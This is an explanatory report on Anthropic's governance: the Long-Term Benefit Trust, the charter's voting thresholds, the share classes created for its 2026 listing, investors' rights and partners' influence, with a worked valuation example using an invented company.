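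Anthropic created "a different kind of stockholder" by amending its charter to add a new class of shares, Class T, and giving all of them to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These shares carry the right to elect and remove some of the directors. The trust is a "purpose trust", which means its trustees pursue a stated aim instead of looking after money for named beneficiaries. That aim matches the public benefit in Anthropic's charter.

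Three lawyers who helped to design the arrangement described its rules. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the answers to the four questions were:

- **Choosing trustees:** Anthropic picked the first five. After that the serving trustees would appoint new ones, for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.
- **Electing directors:** The trust would elect one of the five directors at first, then two, then three.
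- **Advance notice:** Anthropic had to warn the trustees before certain major actions. They could also request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, although the company could refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data.
- **Overruling the trust:** A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

The trust's share of the board grew in stages because Anthropic regarded the structure as an experiment. It wanted to be able to correct mistakes early on, and it thought a young company worked best with simple governance. The charter set the final stage, a majority of the board, for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The trust reached that stage in November 2024, so the board must have determined this in about March 2024.

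Stockholders' power to overrule the trust, a power Anthropic called a "failsafe", attracted the most criticism. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority required, and outsiders did not know who held the votes.

### What the charter revealed in 2024

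In June 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the AI Lab Watch blog, obtained the charter and its earlier versions from Delaware. The charter contained the missing numbers, under the name "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could reach the threshold in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority:

| Votes needed to change the trust's charter rights | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
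|---|---|---|
| **By group (all three must agree)** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | At least 50% |
| All other voting preferred stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| **Or by total** | | |
| All shares with a general vote, leaving out Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |

The early rules allowed changes with simple majorities of the three groups, a looser standard than the "sufficiently large supermajorities" Anthropic had described. The later rules were much stricter. If the seven founders held equal stakes, six would have had to agree under the group method, so any two could have blocked a change. Under the other method, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked it.

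Besides meeting the stockholder threshold, an amendment needed the approval of at least 75% of the board, which meant four of the five directors. Once the trust had elected three directors, no amendment could pass without the votes of at least two of them. The trustees could also remove a director they had elected, so they could stop one who planned to vote for weakening the trust. As long as the trustees were paying attention, stockholders could not have used this process to take away the trust's powers, however many of them agreed.

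Stein-Perlman also found a clause that seemed to go further, barring Anthropic from taking away the Class T stockholder's powers while that stock existed. The stock would exist until the trust itself agreed to convert it. He suspected he had misread the clause, because it seemed to conflict with the rules for amendments.

The charter gave more detail about advance notice than the lawyers had. From July 2024, Anthropic had to notify the trust at least five calendar days before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the total votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%. Five days might be enough for well-prepared trustees to replace some directors, but would leave little time to find good candidates. The notice requirement gave the trustees no veto, so they could stop a deal only through the directors they had elected.

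Stein-Perlman also worried about a clause described in the lawyers' article. The Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the LTBT, let the company "enforce" the trust, along with groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. This seemed to give investors an indirect way to control the trust. But a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue a bad trustee, so Delaware law lets the trust document give that role to someone else. In a later comment on the AI Lab Watch post, Stein-Perlman reported, without having verified it, that an independent person had described the clause as normal and relevant only if the trust broke its own rules.

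Even if the clause is harmless, it would not let the public sue trustees who neglected the public benefit, just as the public cannot sue the directors. Morley and colleagues name only the company and its stockholders as enforcers.

Stein-Perlman tentatively came to think that the voting thresholds were "super reasonable", although he could not work out who held how many votes. He was more troubled by how slowly the trust acted. It had been due to elect a director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps until May 2024. Two of the first five trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had left by April 2024, and the others had not yet replaced them.

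### The September 2026 amendment

By 2026 the board had grown from five seats to seven, and since February the trust had had the right to fill four of them. Anthropic amended the charter again in September, ahead of its share offering. According to loops, whose October post examined the new text, the board then looked like this:

| Elected by | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) |
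| Private investors with voting preferred stock | Yasmin Razavi |
| LTBT | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one seat vacant |

Kreps had resigned in May, and the trustees had not filled the seat five months later. The trust had a majority of the seats, but the vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The charter let the chief executive break a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the board had split along those lines, Dario Amodei would normally have decided the result.

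In the charter, loops found no provision that would let other stockholders overrule the trust. It had a procedure for converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares, but this required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. This fits the reading that Stein-Perlman had thought too strange to be right.

The amendment may not have removed an override that existed in 2024. Even then, stockholders could not have changed the trust's charter rights without the votes of directors whom the trust had elected. For the trust's own stock, loops reports only one change. Anthropic merged the 1,000 Class T shares into one, which did not affect the trust's power because the right to elect directors belongs to the class, however many shares it contains.

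Yet Anthropic had said publicly in 2023 that stockholders could overrule the trustees. If they couldn't do so through the charter alone, the power probably lay in the Trust Agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the trust had published. The charter gives certain rights to whoever holds the Class T share, while the Trust Agreement determines who the trustees are and how they may use the share. If stockholders could rewrite that agreement, they could replace the trustees or tell them how to vote without changing the charter.

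The Voting Agreement was a second unpublished contract. In such agreements, stockholders promise each other to vote in certain ways, often for agreed board candidates. The charter exempted the trust's "entry into the Voting Agreement" from its limits on transferring Class T stock, so the trust seemed to be a party to it. Outsiders could not rule out that the trustees had promised to elect particular people.

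These gaps drew more attention as the offering approached. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, complained on 22 October that Anthropic was courting investors while the trust's terms remained undisclosed. It also said the trust could block important decisions. That power is stronger than anything loops found in the charter, which required Anthropic to notify the trust before actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable AI model or a majority of its shares.

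### The share classes created for the listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus four days later, this time including the trust's terms. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. The charter documents and bylaws are Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5. Exhibit 3.1 in the amended filing is the charter from before the listing, so a reader looking for the current rules will need the later exhibits in that series.

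Rijo does not list a Voting Agreement by that name, although the exhibits include a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement. Voting agreements among private investors usually end when a company lists its shares. Readers can check the stockholders' agreement to see whether any promise by the trust has survived.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, sets out the new share classes. Leaving aside the non-voting Class N shares, which mainly belong to business partners, they are:

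| Class | Holder | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote a share | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | None |
| T (one share) | LTBT | Electing and removing the Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

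The main new feature was the Class F share. The Information had reported the plan in August, in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, and reported in September that Anthropic was asking its stockholders to approve it, in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Besides Dario and Daniela Amodei, the co-founders are Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark.

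Founders of technology companies often keep extra votes, but Anthropic's founders are unusual in that their votes don't depend on how many shares they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that issuing new stock cannot dilute the Class F share, and that the founders would keep a say over it even after giving away 98% of their stock. Each of them has pledged to give away 80%.

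The founders hold more than 50.1% of the general vote because they also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. Since many of the other shares carry no vote, the founders' Class A stock adds at least five percentage points, bringing their total above 55% until they sell it or give it away.

The founders who remain in the company that holds the Class F share decide by majority how to vote it. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days. With the minimum of three, two founders could direct a majority of the general vote.

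The Class E shares give employees a say in a few decisions. In its first prospectus, Anthropic planned to authorize them upon completion of the offering, but the amended version changed the timing to immediately before completion. According to Rijo, employees lose these shares if they join a rival.

### Who chooses the trustees now

The trustees still choose new members themselves, by majority vote, according to Zinner's (2026) account of the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on reappointment. They must give the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board advance notice of an appointment.

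Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder can elect most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power. The trust's control of the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that hears about new trustees in advance. Advance notice does not include the power to stop an appointment, and the 2023 design already required the trustees to consult the chief executive, but a founder will have an early chance to object.

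The membership has turned over almost completely since 2023:

| First trustees (2023) | Trustees at the filing of the prospectus (October 2026) |
|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, Clinton Health Access Initiative (chair) | Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) |
| Jason Matheny, RAND Corporation | Richard Fontaine, Center for a New American Security |
| Kanika Bahl, Evidence Action | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve |
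| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | Christopher Stubbs, Harvard physicist |
| Zach Robinson, Effective Ventures US | Vacant |

Some appointments have been brief. Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined the trust, but he is not among the four. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July and said that the trustees hold no equity in the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's arrival on 21 October, five days before Anthropic filed the prospectus.

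Turnover among the trustees can be a sign of independence or of weakness. Anthropic selected only the first group, so other trustees chose three of the current four. However, when Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it described new trustees as selected "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has had some influence over the later choices. Trustees who stay for a short time may also not learn enough about the company to challenge its managers.

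### Electing a Class T director

To fill an empty Class T seat, the trustees agree on a candidate and vote the trust's single share. Class A and Class F shares have no vote on these seats, so the founders and the public can't outvote the trust. The trust can also remove a Class T director.

However, Zinner notes that one of the four seats carries an additional approval requirement. Whoever holds that right could refuse every candidate, leaving the trust with three of six directors and no majority. If the right belongs to the founders or to directors they elect, the trust could not form a board majority against the founders' wishes. The charter adopted at the listing should name the holder, which is one of the first things to check.

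A majority of the board has broad powers, including replacing the chief executive, but the trustees themselves have far less power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who thought Anthropic was making a dangerous mistake could advise the board, or replace some of its members and hope the new ones would act. They could not order the company to change course, and any new director would have a legal duty to exercise independent judgment.

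### Electing one of the other directors

The general vote fills the other three seats. If four of the seven founders agree to support a candidate, the Class F share supplies 50.1% of the vote and the candidate wins, even if every Class A holder apart from the founders is opposed. According to the prospectus, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

Suppose three founders support the candidate, three oppose, and one refuses to take a side. The Class F votes then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so if Class A holders vote 60% to 40% against the candidate, the candidate loses by that margin. A deadlock therefore leaves the decision to the holders of ordinary voting shares, including the founders themselves. This gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private.

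The listing also gave the founders more influence over one board seat. Before that, private investors elected one of the three directors whom the trust did not choose. The general vote, in which the founders have a majority, now decides all three seats.

When the Class F share expires, only Class A holders will have the general vote. They still won't be able to take over the board, because the trust will keep its four seats. According to KSL, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the directors would then face election in any year, which would slow an outside investor trying to replace them.

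### Changing the trust's powers

The 2023 design let the trustees and stockholders change the trust by agreement, and nothing suggests that the listing changed this. Changes that the trustees oppose are a harder case, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the LTBT. Popular AI describes the Class E shares as carrying votes on "specified protections". The two descriptions are consistent, and a vote on the trust is probably one of the main reasons the Class E shares exist.

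If so, Anthropic has kept the failsafe but changed who can use it. Under the 2024 charter, a change needed the agreement of investors with preferred stock, unless its supporters held 75% (later 85%) of all general votes. Employees had no separate vote. Now the key groups are the company's leaders and employees.

The percentages determine how strong a protection this is. They should be in the charter adopted at the listing and in the Trust Agreement, where searching for "Class E" is the quickest way to find them. The 2024 charter is a useful comparison:

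| What to look for | Rule in the 2024 charter, from November 2025 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| How many founders must agree | Holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, under the group method | A simple majority would need only four of seven |
| How many employees must agree | No separate vote | Half of the votes cast is far easier to get than half of all Class E shares |
| Whether the board must approve | At least 75% of directors | The trust's own directors could block the change |
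| Whether the trustees receive notice | Five days before a transfer of half the votes | Trustees with no warning could not respond |

The line on board approval matters most. With seven directors, a 75% rule would require six votes, including at least three from the trust's four directors. Founders and employees could hardly "overrule" the trust if they needed those three votes. So if Mowshowitz is right, either Anthropic dropped the 75% rule for this kind of change or the override works through the Trust Agreement.

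A vote by the four Class T directors to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would test these arrangements. The founders could not reverse the decision through the general vote, because it fills only three seats. They would have to persuade enough employees to join them in voting to strip the trust of its powers. Anthropic's employees would therefore have a formal vote, which OpenAI's employees lacked when they helped to bring back Sam Altman in 2023.

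The outcome would then depend on how independent the employees are. Many of them may care deeply about safety, and some might side with the trustees. But they work for the managers who would be asking for their votes, and the trust's supporters could not count on help from anyone who had left for a competitor. Employees who own Anthropic stock would also have money at stake, unlike the trustees.

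### Which outside inferences held up

The prospectus gave outsiders a chance to check several years of educated guesses:

| Inference | What the 2026 filings show |
|---|---|
| Class T stock lasts until the trust agrees to convert it (Stein-Perlman, 2024) | Partly confirmed. The share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for its disappearance |
| Anthropic would amend the charter again to give the founders special votes (loops) | Confirmed by the Class F share |
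| The Trust Agreement might appear with the listing documents (loops) | Confirmed |
| Trustee selection might involve unpublished rules (loops) | Confirmed in part, by the notice to the board's committee |
| A large majority of stockholders could dissolve the trust (loops) | An override exists, but Mowshowitz's reading gives it to founders and employees |
| The trust might face limits on whom it can elect (loops) | One of its four seats needs extra approval, though not necessarily because of the Voting Agreement |

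Outsiders' guesses about structure were mostly right, which suggests that charters are useful evidence. Their guesses about who would hold the override were less accurate. They expected investors to hold it because Anthropic and its lawyers had described it that way in 2023, and no public document before the prospectus contradicted that description.

### The case for the structure and the case against it

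Anthropic has defended the founders' votes in its prospectus, describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Class F share also protects the trust from outside investors, because it keeps more than half of the general vote off the market. At a listed company without such a share, a hostile investor could buy enough votes to challenge the company's rules.

The obvious objection to letting the founders help overrule the trustees is that the founders have their own interests. At the offering price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. Anthropic created the trust so that people without such a stake would choose most of the directors, and giving the founders this power seems to undo part of that design. The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity weaken the objection but don't remove it. A founder who kept a fifth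 would still have about $4 billion, and founders can also be attached to their jobs and plans for reasons other than money.

Anthropic's argument for a failsafe still has some merit. The company admitted in 2023 that new institutions rarely work perfectly at first. The trustees choose each other, and no voter outside the trust can ordinarily dismiss them. If they became careless, or if a faction captured the trust, a company that many people depend on would need a way to overrule it. Requiring two separate groups to agree is a better safeguard than letting the founders act alone. But Anthropic also promised in 2023 that overruling the trust would become harder as its technology grew more powerful. Whether it kept that promise in the listing depends on the percentages.

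Mowshowitz complains instead that the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the list of trustees supports this. In 2023 the trustees included Christiano, who had founded an AI alignment organization. The four trustees in October 2026 have backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics. None of them is mainly known for AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise.

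The best answer is that the trustees mainly choose directors rather than evaluate models, and that Bernanke or Fontaine may be better than a technical researcher at judging whether a board member will stand up to a chief executive. The trustees can also ask the company for information and resources. That answer would be more convincing if the trust had chosen AI safety specialists as directors. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Both have managed serious risks in other fields, but they will have to rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical ones.

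The trust's composition will matter more as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the LTBT to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone. Anthropic has planned for the Class T share disappearing or passing to someone not committed to Anthropic's mission. According to KSL, the directors would then still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit. That would leave them under the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, without the trustees Anthropic added in 2023 because it thought that duty was not enough.

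## Finding investors' rights in a charter

Before Anthropic listed its shares, private investors elected only one of its seven directors. They relied mainly on the terms of their preferred stock for protection, and a Delaware company normally sets out such terms in its charter. Anthropic's are in Article IV. The version of the charter from just before the listing is free to read as Exhibit 3.1 to the amended prospectus.

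| Right | Words to search for | Anthropic's terms before the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Order of payment in a sale | "Liquidation preference" | Original issue price back, with every series ranking equally |
| Conversion to common stock | "Conversion price" | One common share for each preferred share |
| Protection against dilution | "Adjustment", "exempted securities" | Applied to some new share issues, unless the investors' director approved them |
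| Board seat | "Electing Preferred" | One of seven |
| Investors' consent | "Protective provisions", "written consent" | Included group votes on changes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's charter rights |

### Payment in a sale and conversion

The liquidation preference is the amount that preferred stockholders can take back first in a sale. Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares, lists the same terms for every series from C to H on its *Anthropic stock* page. Each had a "1x" preference, meaning investors could take back the original issue price once. All the series ranked equally, so if a sale raised too little to repay everyone, they would share the money in proportion.

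The stock was also "non-participating", so investors had to choose between taking the preference and converting to common stock. The 6% dividend was non-cumulative, which means dividends the board didn't declare would not build up and increase the payment in a sale.

Larch Labs, the invented company, shows how the choice works when investors have paid different prices. Suppose its first outside investor, Ash, paid £20 million for 20 million preferred shares at £1 each, and its parent, Harbour, holds 80 million common shares. A second fund, Birch, then pays £100 million for 25 million preferred shares at £4 each. Both funds have the same terms as Anthropic's investors. The money from a sale, after Larch's debts, would divide like this:

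| Sale proceeds | Ash | Birch | Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100m | £16.7m (preference) | £83.3m (preference) | Nothing |
| £300m | £40m (converts) | £100m (preference) | £160m |
| £750m | £120m (converts) | £150m (converts) | £480m |

In the £300 million sale, Birch would get only £60 million by converting, so it takes back its £100 million. That leaves £200 million for the other 100 million shares, or £2 each, so Ash doubles its money by converting. Ash converts if the sale raises more than £200 million. Birch converts only if it raises more than £500 million, because each of the 125 million shares is then worth more than the £4 Birch paid.

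Small changes in the wording can greatly change how much each shareholder receives. If Birch's stock were participating, Birch would take its £100 million from the £300 million sale and then a fifth of the remainder, £140 million in total. Harbour's payment would fall to £128 million. If Birch ranked ahead of Ash, Birch would take all the proceeds of the £100 million sale.

Anthropic's investors had very different thresholds too. According to Forge, the funding round of May 2026 included shares with original issue prices of $589.01, $50.48 and $20.93. The cheaper ones probably went to holders of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares on terms agreed earlier. If someone had bought Anthropic that summer for half its $965 billion valuation, investors who had paid $589.01 would have taken their money back, while holders of the $20.93 shares would have converted. (The much larger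 number of shares in the prospectus implies a later share split, so these prices aren't comparable with the $83 offering price.)

### Protection against dilution

Every new share reduces the percentage that existing holders own. Investors usually accept this when the new shares sell for more than they paid. An anti-dilution clause protects them when the company sells shares for less, by lowering the price at which their preferred stock converts. Each preferred share then becomes more than one common share. A common formula is:

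new conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

A is the number of shares before the new issue, B is the number the new investors could have bought with the same money at the old price, and C is the number the company actually issues. Suppose Larch runs into trouble and sells 25 million shares at £2, raising £50 million. Birch's conversion price falls from £4 to £3.67 (4 × 137.5 ÷ 150), so its 25 million preferred shares now convert into about 27.3 million common shares. Ash paid only £1, so it gets no adjustment. A harsher clause, called a full ratchet, would cut Birch's conversion price to £2, and its preferred shares would convert into 50 million common shares.

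The list of exempt share issues can matter as much as the formula. Anthropic issued some stock at $20.93 in 2025 and 2026, below the $30 most Series D investors paid in 2023 and 2024. Yet Forge still shows Series D converting one for one. The charter may have exempted shares that settled older notes, or Forge may have missed an adjustment.

Under the September 2026 charter, a simple majority of the board could issue more of the authorized shares. But loops found that issuing some shares, such as those for a new employee option plan, would trigger the anti-dilution protection unless the director elected by preferred stockholders approved. That director couldn't block the shares but could make issuing them more costly for common stockholders.

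### The investors' director

Venture investors often ask for a board seat that only they can fill. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US trade group, publishes model documents that many start-ups adapt. NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement* describes a director whom preferred stockholders elect "exclusively and as a separate class", so common stockholders have no vote on the seat. At Anthropic this director was called the "Electing Preferred Director", whom loops takes to be Yasmin Razavi. Such a director still has the same legal duties as the rest of the board, so Razavi could not simply follow investors' instructions.

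Earlier charters gave this director more power. According to loops, certain matters needed the approval of either this director or 61% of all directors. The charter did not list those matters but referred to the investors' rights agreement, which was then unpublished. The rule was added to the charter sometime between September 2023 and March 2025.

On a board of five, 61% meant four directors. From November 2024, the trust had the right to elect three, or 60%. Three trust-elected directors therefore could not have approved a listed matter without the support of Razavi or one of the two founders on the board.

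How much this weakened the trust depends on which decisions were on the list. NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) offers optional terms that require an investor director's approval for decisions including borrowing above a set limit, changing the main business, and hiring or dismissing senior executives. If Anthropic's list included dismissing the chief executive, the trust's directors could not have replaced Dario Amodei without that approval, even with a majority. The rule would have made little difference to the trust if the list covered only loans and similar financial matters.

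The September 2026 charter dropped the 61% rule and left the investors' director with only the anti-dilution role. But loops thought the director probably still had some other powers under the investors' rights agreement.

### Actions that need investors' consent

A charter can also require the company to get consent from the preferred stockholders themselves. These requirements, called "protective provisions," usually cover selling or closing the company, creating stock that ranks equally with or above theirs, and changing the charter in ways that hurt them. Unlike directors, stockholders can generally vote in their own interest.

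It matters which investors have to agree. In the group vote on changing the trust's charter rights, the early Series A investors counted separately, although later investors had put in far more money. The charter text that AI Lab Watch quoted also excluded "Non-Voting Preferred Stock" from these votes.

A charter may not list all of an investor's consent rights. Since 2024, section 122(18) of Delaware's corporate law has expressly allowed a company to promise stockholders by contract that it will not take certain actions without their approval. The company doesn't have to file such a contract with the state.

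### Class N shares

Amazon and Google are two of Anthropic's largest outside stockholders, but they hold Class N stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says Class N has the same economic rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, but no votes except where the law requires them. Zinner puts the companies' holdings after the offering at 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google. Both percentages fell slightly when the underwriters then bought extra shares.

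Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 313 million Class N shares at the listing, for about $26 billion, to other partners, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners. They paid the public price of $83 a share, although Class N shares carry no vote. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic gave its Public Benefit Fund another 846.8 million Class N shares, or roughly 5% of its stock.

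Few votes are "required by law." Delaware gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm the class's special rights, even if its shares normally have no votes. The courts read this rule narrowly. In a 2024 case involving Fox and Snap, the Delaware Supreme Court refused a class vote on an amendment that limited lawsuits against officers, because the right to sue was not special to that class.

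Class N holders can still sue as stockholders. While Anthropic was private, stockholders needed at least 2% of its shares, voting or non-voting, to sue over the public benefit, so Google was one of the few investors large enough to meet that minimum alone.

A non-voting Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its shares to a pension fund, the fund could vote them, but they would stay non-voting if Amazon moved them to one of its own subsidiaries. A large sale would dilute the votes of other Class A holders but not the founders' Class F share of the vote, which is fixed at 50.1%.

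The restriction applies to the shares, not to the partner that owns them, so it would not by itself stop Amazon or Google from buying ordinary Class A shares, which carry votes, on Nasdaq. A limit on such purchases would have to come from a contract or competition law.

### What ended at the listing

Preferred stock normally converts into common stock when a company lists, and Anthropic's did. Its stockholders now hold five classes of common stock. According to Zinner, Amazon's notes also converted into shares as the company went public.

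Conversion ended the preferred stockholders' right to be paid first, their anti-dilution protection, their separate consent votes under the charter and their own board seat. Investors who had paid $589.01 a share were no longer guaranteed to get that back in a sale.

In return they got shares that are much easier to sell. While Anthropic was private, its bylaws voided any transfer made without the board's approval, as Anthropic (2026) warned in a notice about investment scams. Large holders often agree not to sell for some months after a listing, but can usually sell on the market after that.

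Special rights could also return through "blank check" preferred stock, which lets the board create a new series and choose its terms without asking stockholders. Many listed companies have it, but NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation* describes it as unusual for a venture-backed company. This provision is worth searching for in Anthropic's new charter, because it would let the board give a partner votes or payment priority that Class N lacks.

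### What the contracts hide

The investors' rights agreement that loops could not read in early October is now public. Rijo lists it among Exhibits 4.1 to 4.7 of the prospectus. Such agreements commonly let investors receive financial information, buy shares in later rounds and require the company to register their shares for public sale. Many of these rights end when the company lists, so the filed version may not contain the old list of matters that needed approval from the investors' director.

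An investor can hold rights that do not appear in a company's charter. Google had a side letter with Anthropic, a private agreement that gives one investor extra terms, which it first signed in October 2022 and last revised in August 2024. According to the *Full text decision* on the partnership by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, Google had the right to be consulted on "significant business issues" and to advise and address Anthropic. No version of Anthropic's charter contains these rights, and the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was examining Amazon's investment.

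The prospectus exhibits include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but Anthropic blacked out large parts of them. SEC rules let a company withhold terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. Rijo found that the missing terms include the revenue targets behind Google's funding, the computing capacity behind Amazon's, and several prices at which notes convert into shares. Readers can see that Google may attach revenue conditions to its money, but they can't tell how close Anthropic is to missing them.

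Even the published terms can be hard to reconcile. Rijo reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, but Amazon owned 14.6% after the offering. The cap may cover only some of its shares or only certain purchases, or the two companies may have changed it. Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic* reported a 15% limit for Google. Google's agreement to buy shares at the listing also had a threshold, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Any money that would have taken Google over the threshold would have gone into a note instead, so the threshold limited Google's ownership but not how much money it could provide.

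### Influence without votes

A partner can pressure Anthropic without a vote if Anthropic needs the partner's chips, money or customers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The marketplaces bill customers and pass on the money after taking a fee. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

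Some of the financing also depends on conditions. Google still has $10 billion to provide under an earlier agreement, and AMD will buy up to $2.5 billion more stock as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips. Broadcom has agreed to accept notes worth up to $42 billion in place of rent on computing equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during a "Breach Period" under the contract. A partner with terms like these could refuse to waive a missed target, or ask for something in return for waiving it.

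The best evidence against such influence is the CMA's investigation, which looked at Google's shares, consultation rights and role as a supplier of computing, distribution and funding. Verdict reports that the CMA found no indication that Google could exercise "material influence" over Anthropic. That is the lowest level of control in UK merger law, so the finding covers more than majority control.

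But the CMA reached this conclusion in 2024, when Anthropic was much smaller and its UK turnover was below £70 million. Anthropic's contracts with partners have grown enormously since then. The finding is good evidence that the side letter did not give Google control in 2024, but weaker evidence about the arrangements in 2026.

In February 2025, Anthropic asked to take part in the US government's monopoly case against Google, because the government had proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies. According to MLex (2025), Anthropic argued that Google had no votes, no board seat and no exclusive rights to Anthropic's products, but that ending the relationship would harm Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to keep Google as an investor, so it had reason to emphasize both points. Both can be true, since a company can depend heavily on a partner that has no formal say in its decisions.

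Anthropic also has some bargaining power. It buys computing from several competing companies, and a partner that imposed harsh terms would reduce the value of its own stake in Anthropic. The marketplaces' share of revenue fell slightly, from 48% in the first nine months of 2025. The listing raised about $117 billion after costs, which makes Anthropic less dependent on any one partner's financing. But it still needs chips, and most of the suppliers it would turn to are also stockholders.

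Zinner points out that suppliers' contract rights are not evidence that they have used them to pressure Anthropic, and no public filing has shown this so far. Large partners probably influence commercial decisions, such as which chips Anthropic uses and where it sells its models. There is much less reason to think they can direct the company as a whole.

Future filings may provide better evidence. As a listed company, Anthropic must report major contracts outside its ordinary business, and important changes to them, on Form 8-K within four business days. If a partner waived a funding target and then received new exclusive rights, that would be a strong sign of influence.

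## Estimating a valuation from share filings

The $965 billion valuation of Anthropic that the press reported in May 2026 is the price of its newest preferred shares multiplied by its total number of shares. Nobody had offered that amount for the company. An outsider can often try the same calculation, because a charter normally states the original issue price of each series, but the number of shares is harder to find.

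### The calculation

1. Get the charter amendment that the company filed for the funding round, and find the new series in the article on stock.
2. Multiply the original issue price by the number of shares authorized for that series. The result is the most money the company could raise by selling it.
3. Add up all the company's shares, including those that options and convertible securities could become, and multiply the total by the same price. The result is the headline valuation.

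headline valuation = newest original issue price × fully diluted shares

Birch, the second investor in the invented Larch Labs, paid £4 a share. If Larch's charter authorized 30 million shares of Birch's series, an outsider would calculate that Larch could raise up to £120 million, although Birch bought only 25 million shares for £100 million. After the sale, Larch has 125 million shares. If employees also hold options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) over 15 million more, the fully diluted count is 140 million and the headline valuation, at £4 a share, is £560 million. This is a "post-money" valuation because it includes Birch's £100 million. The "pre-money" valuation, which excludes it, is £460 million.

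| Share count | What it includes | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | Every share the charter allows | Charter |
| Issued, or outstanding | Shares that someone owns now | UK allotment forms; US prospectus |
| Fully diluted | Outstanding shares plus options, promised shares and convertible securities | Prospectus, in pieces; press reports |

The number of authorized shares is the most a company can issue without amending its charter. Lawyers usually set it higher than needed to leave room for late investors and for notes that may convert into shares, since another amendment would need another stockholder vote. At the next round, companies often reduce the authorized number for an older series to the number they sold. The gap between authorized and issued shares is therefore usually largest for the newest series, which is the one outsiders most want to know about.

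### Anthropic's early funding rounds

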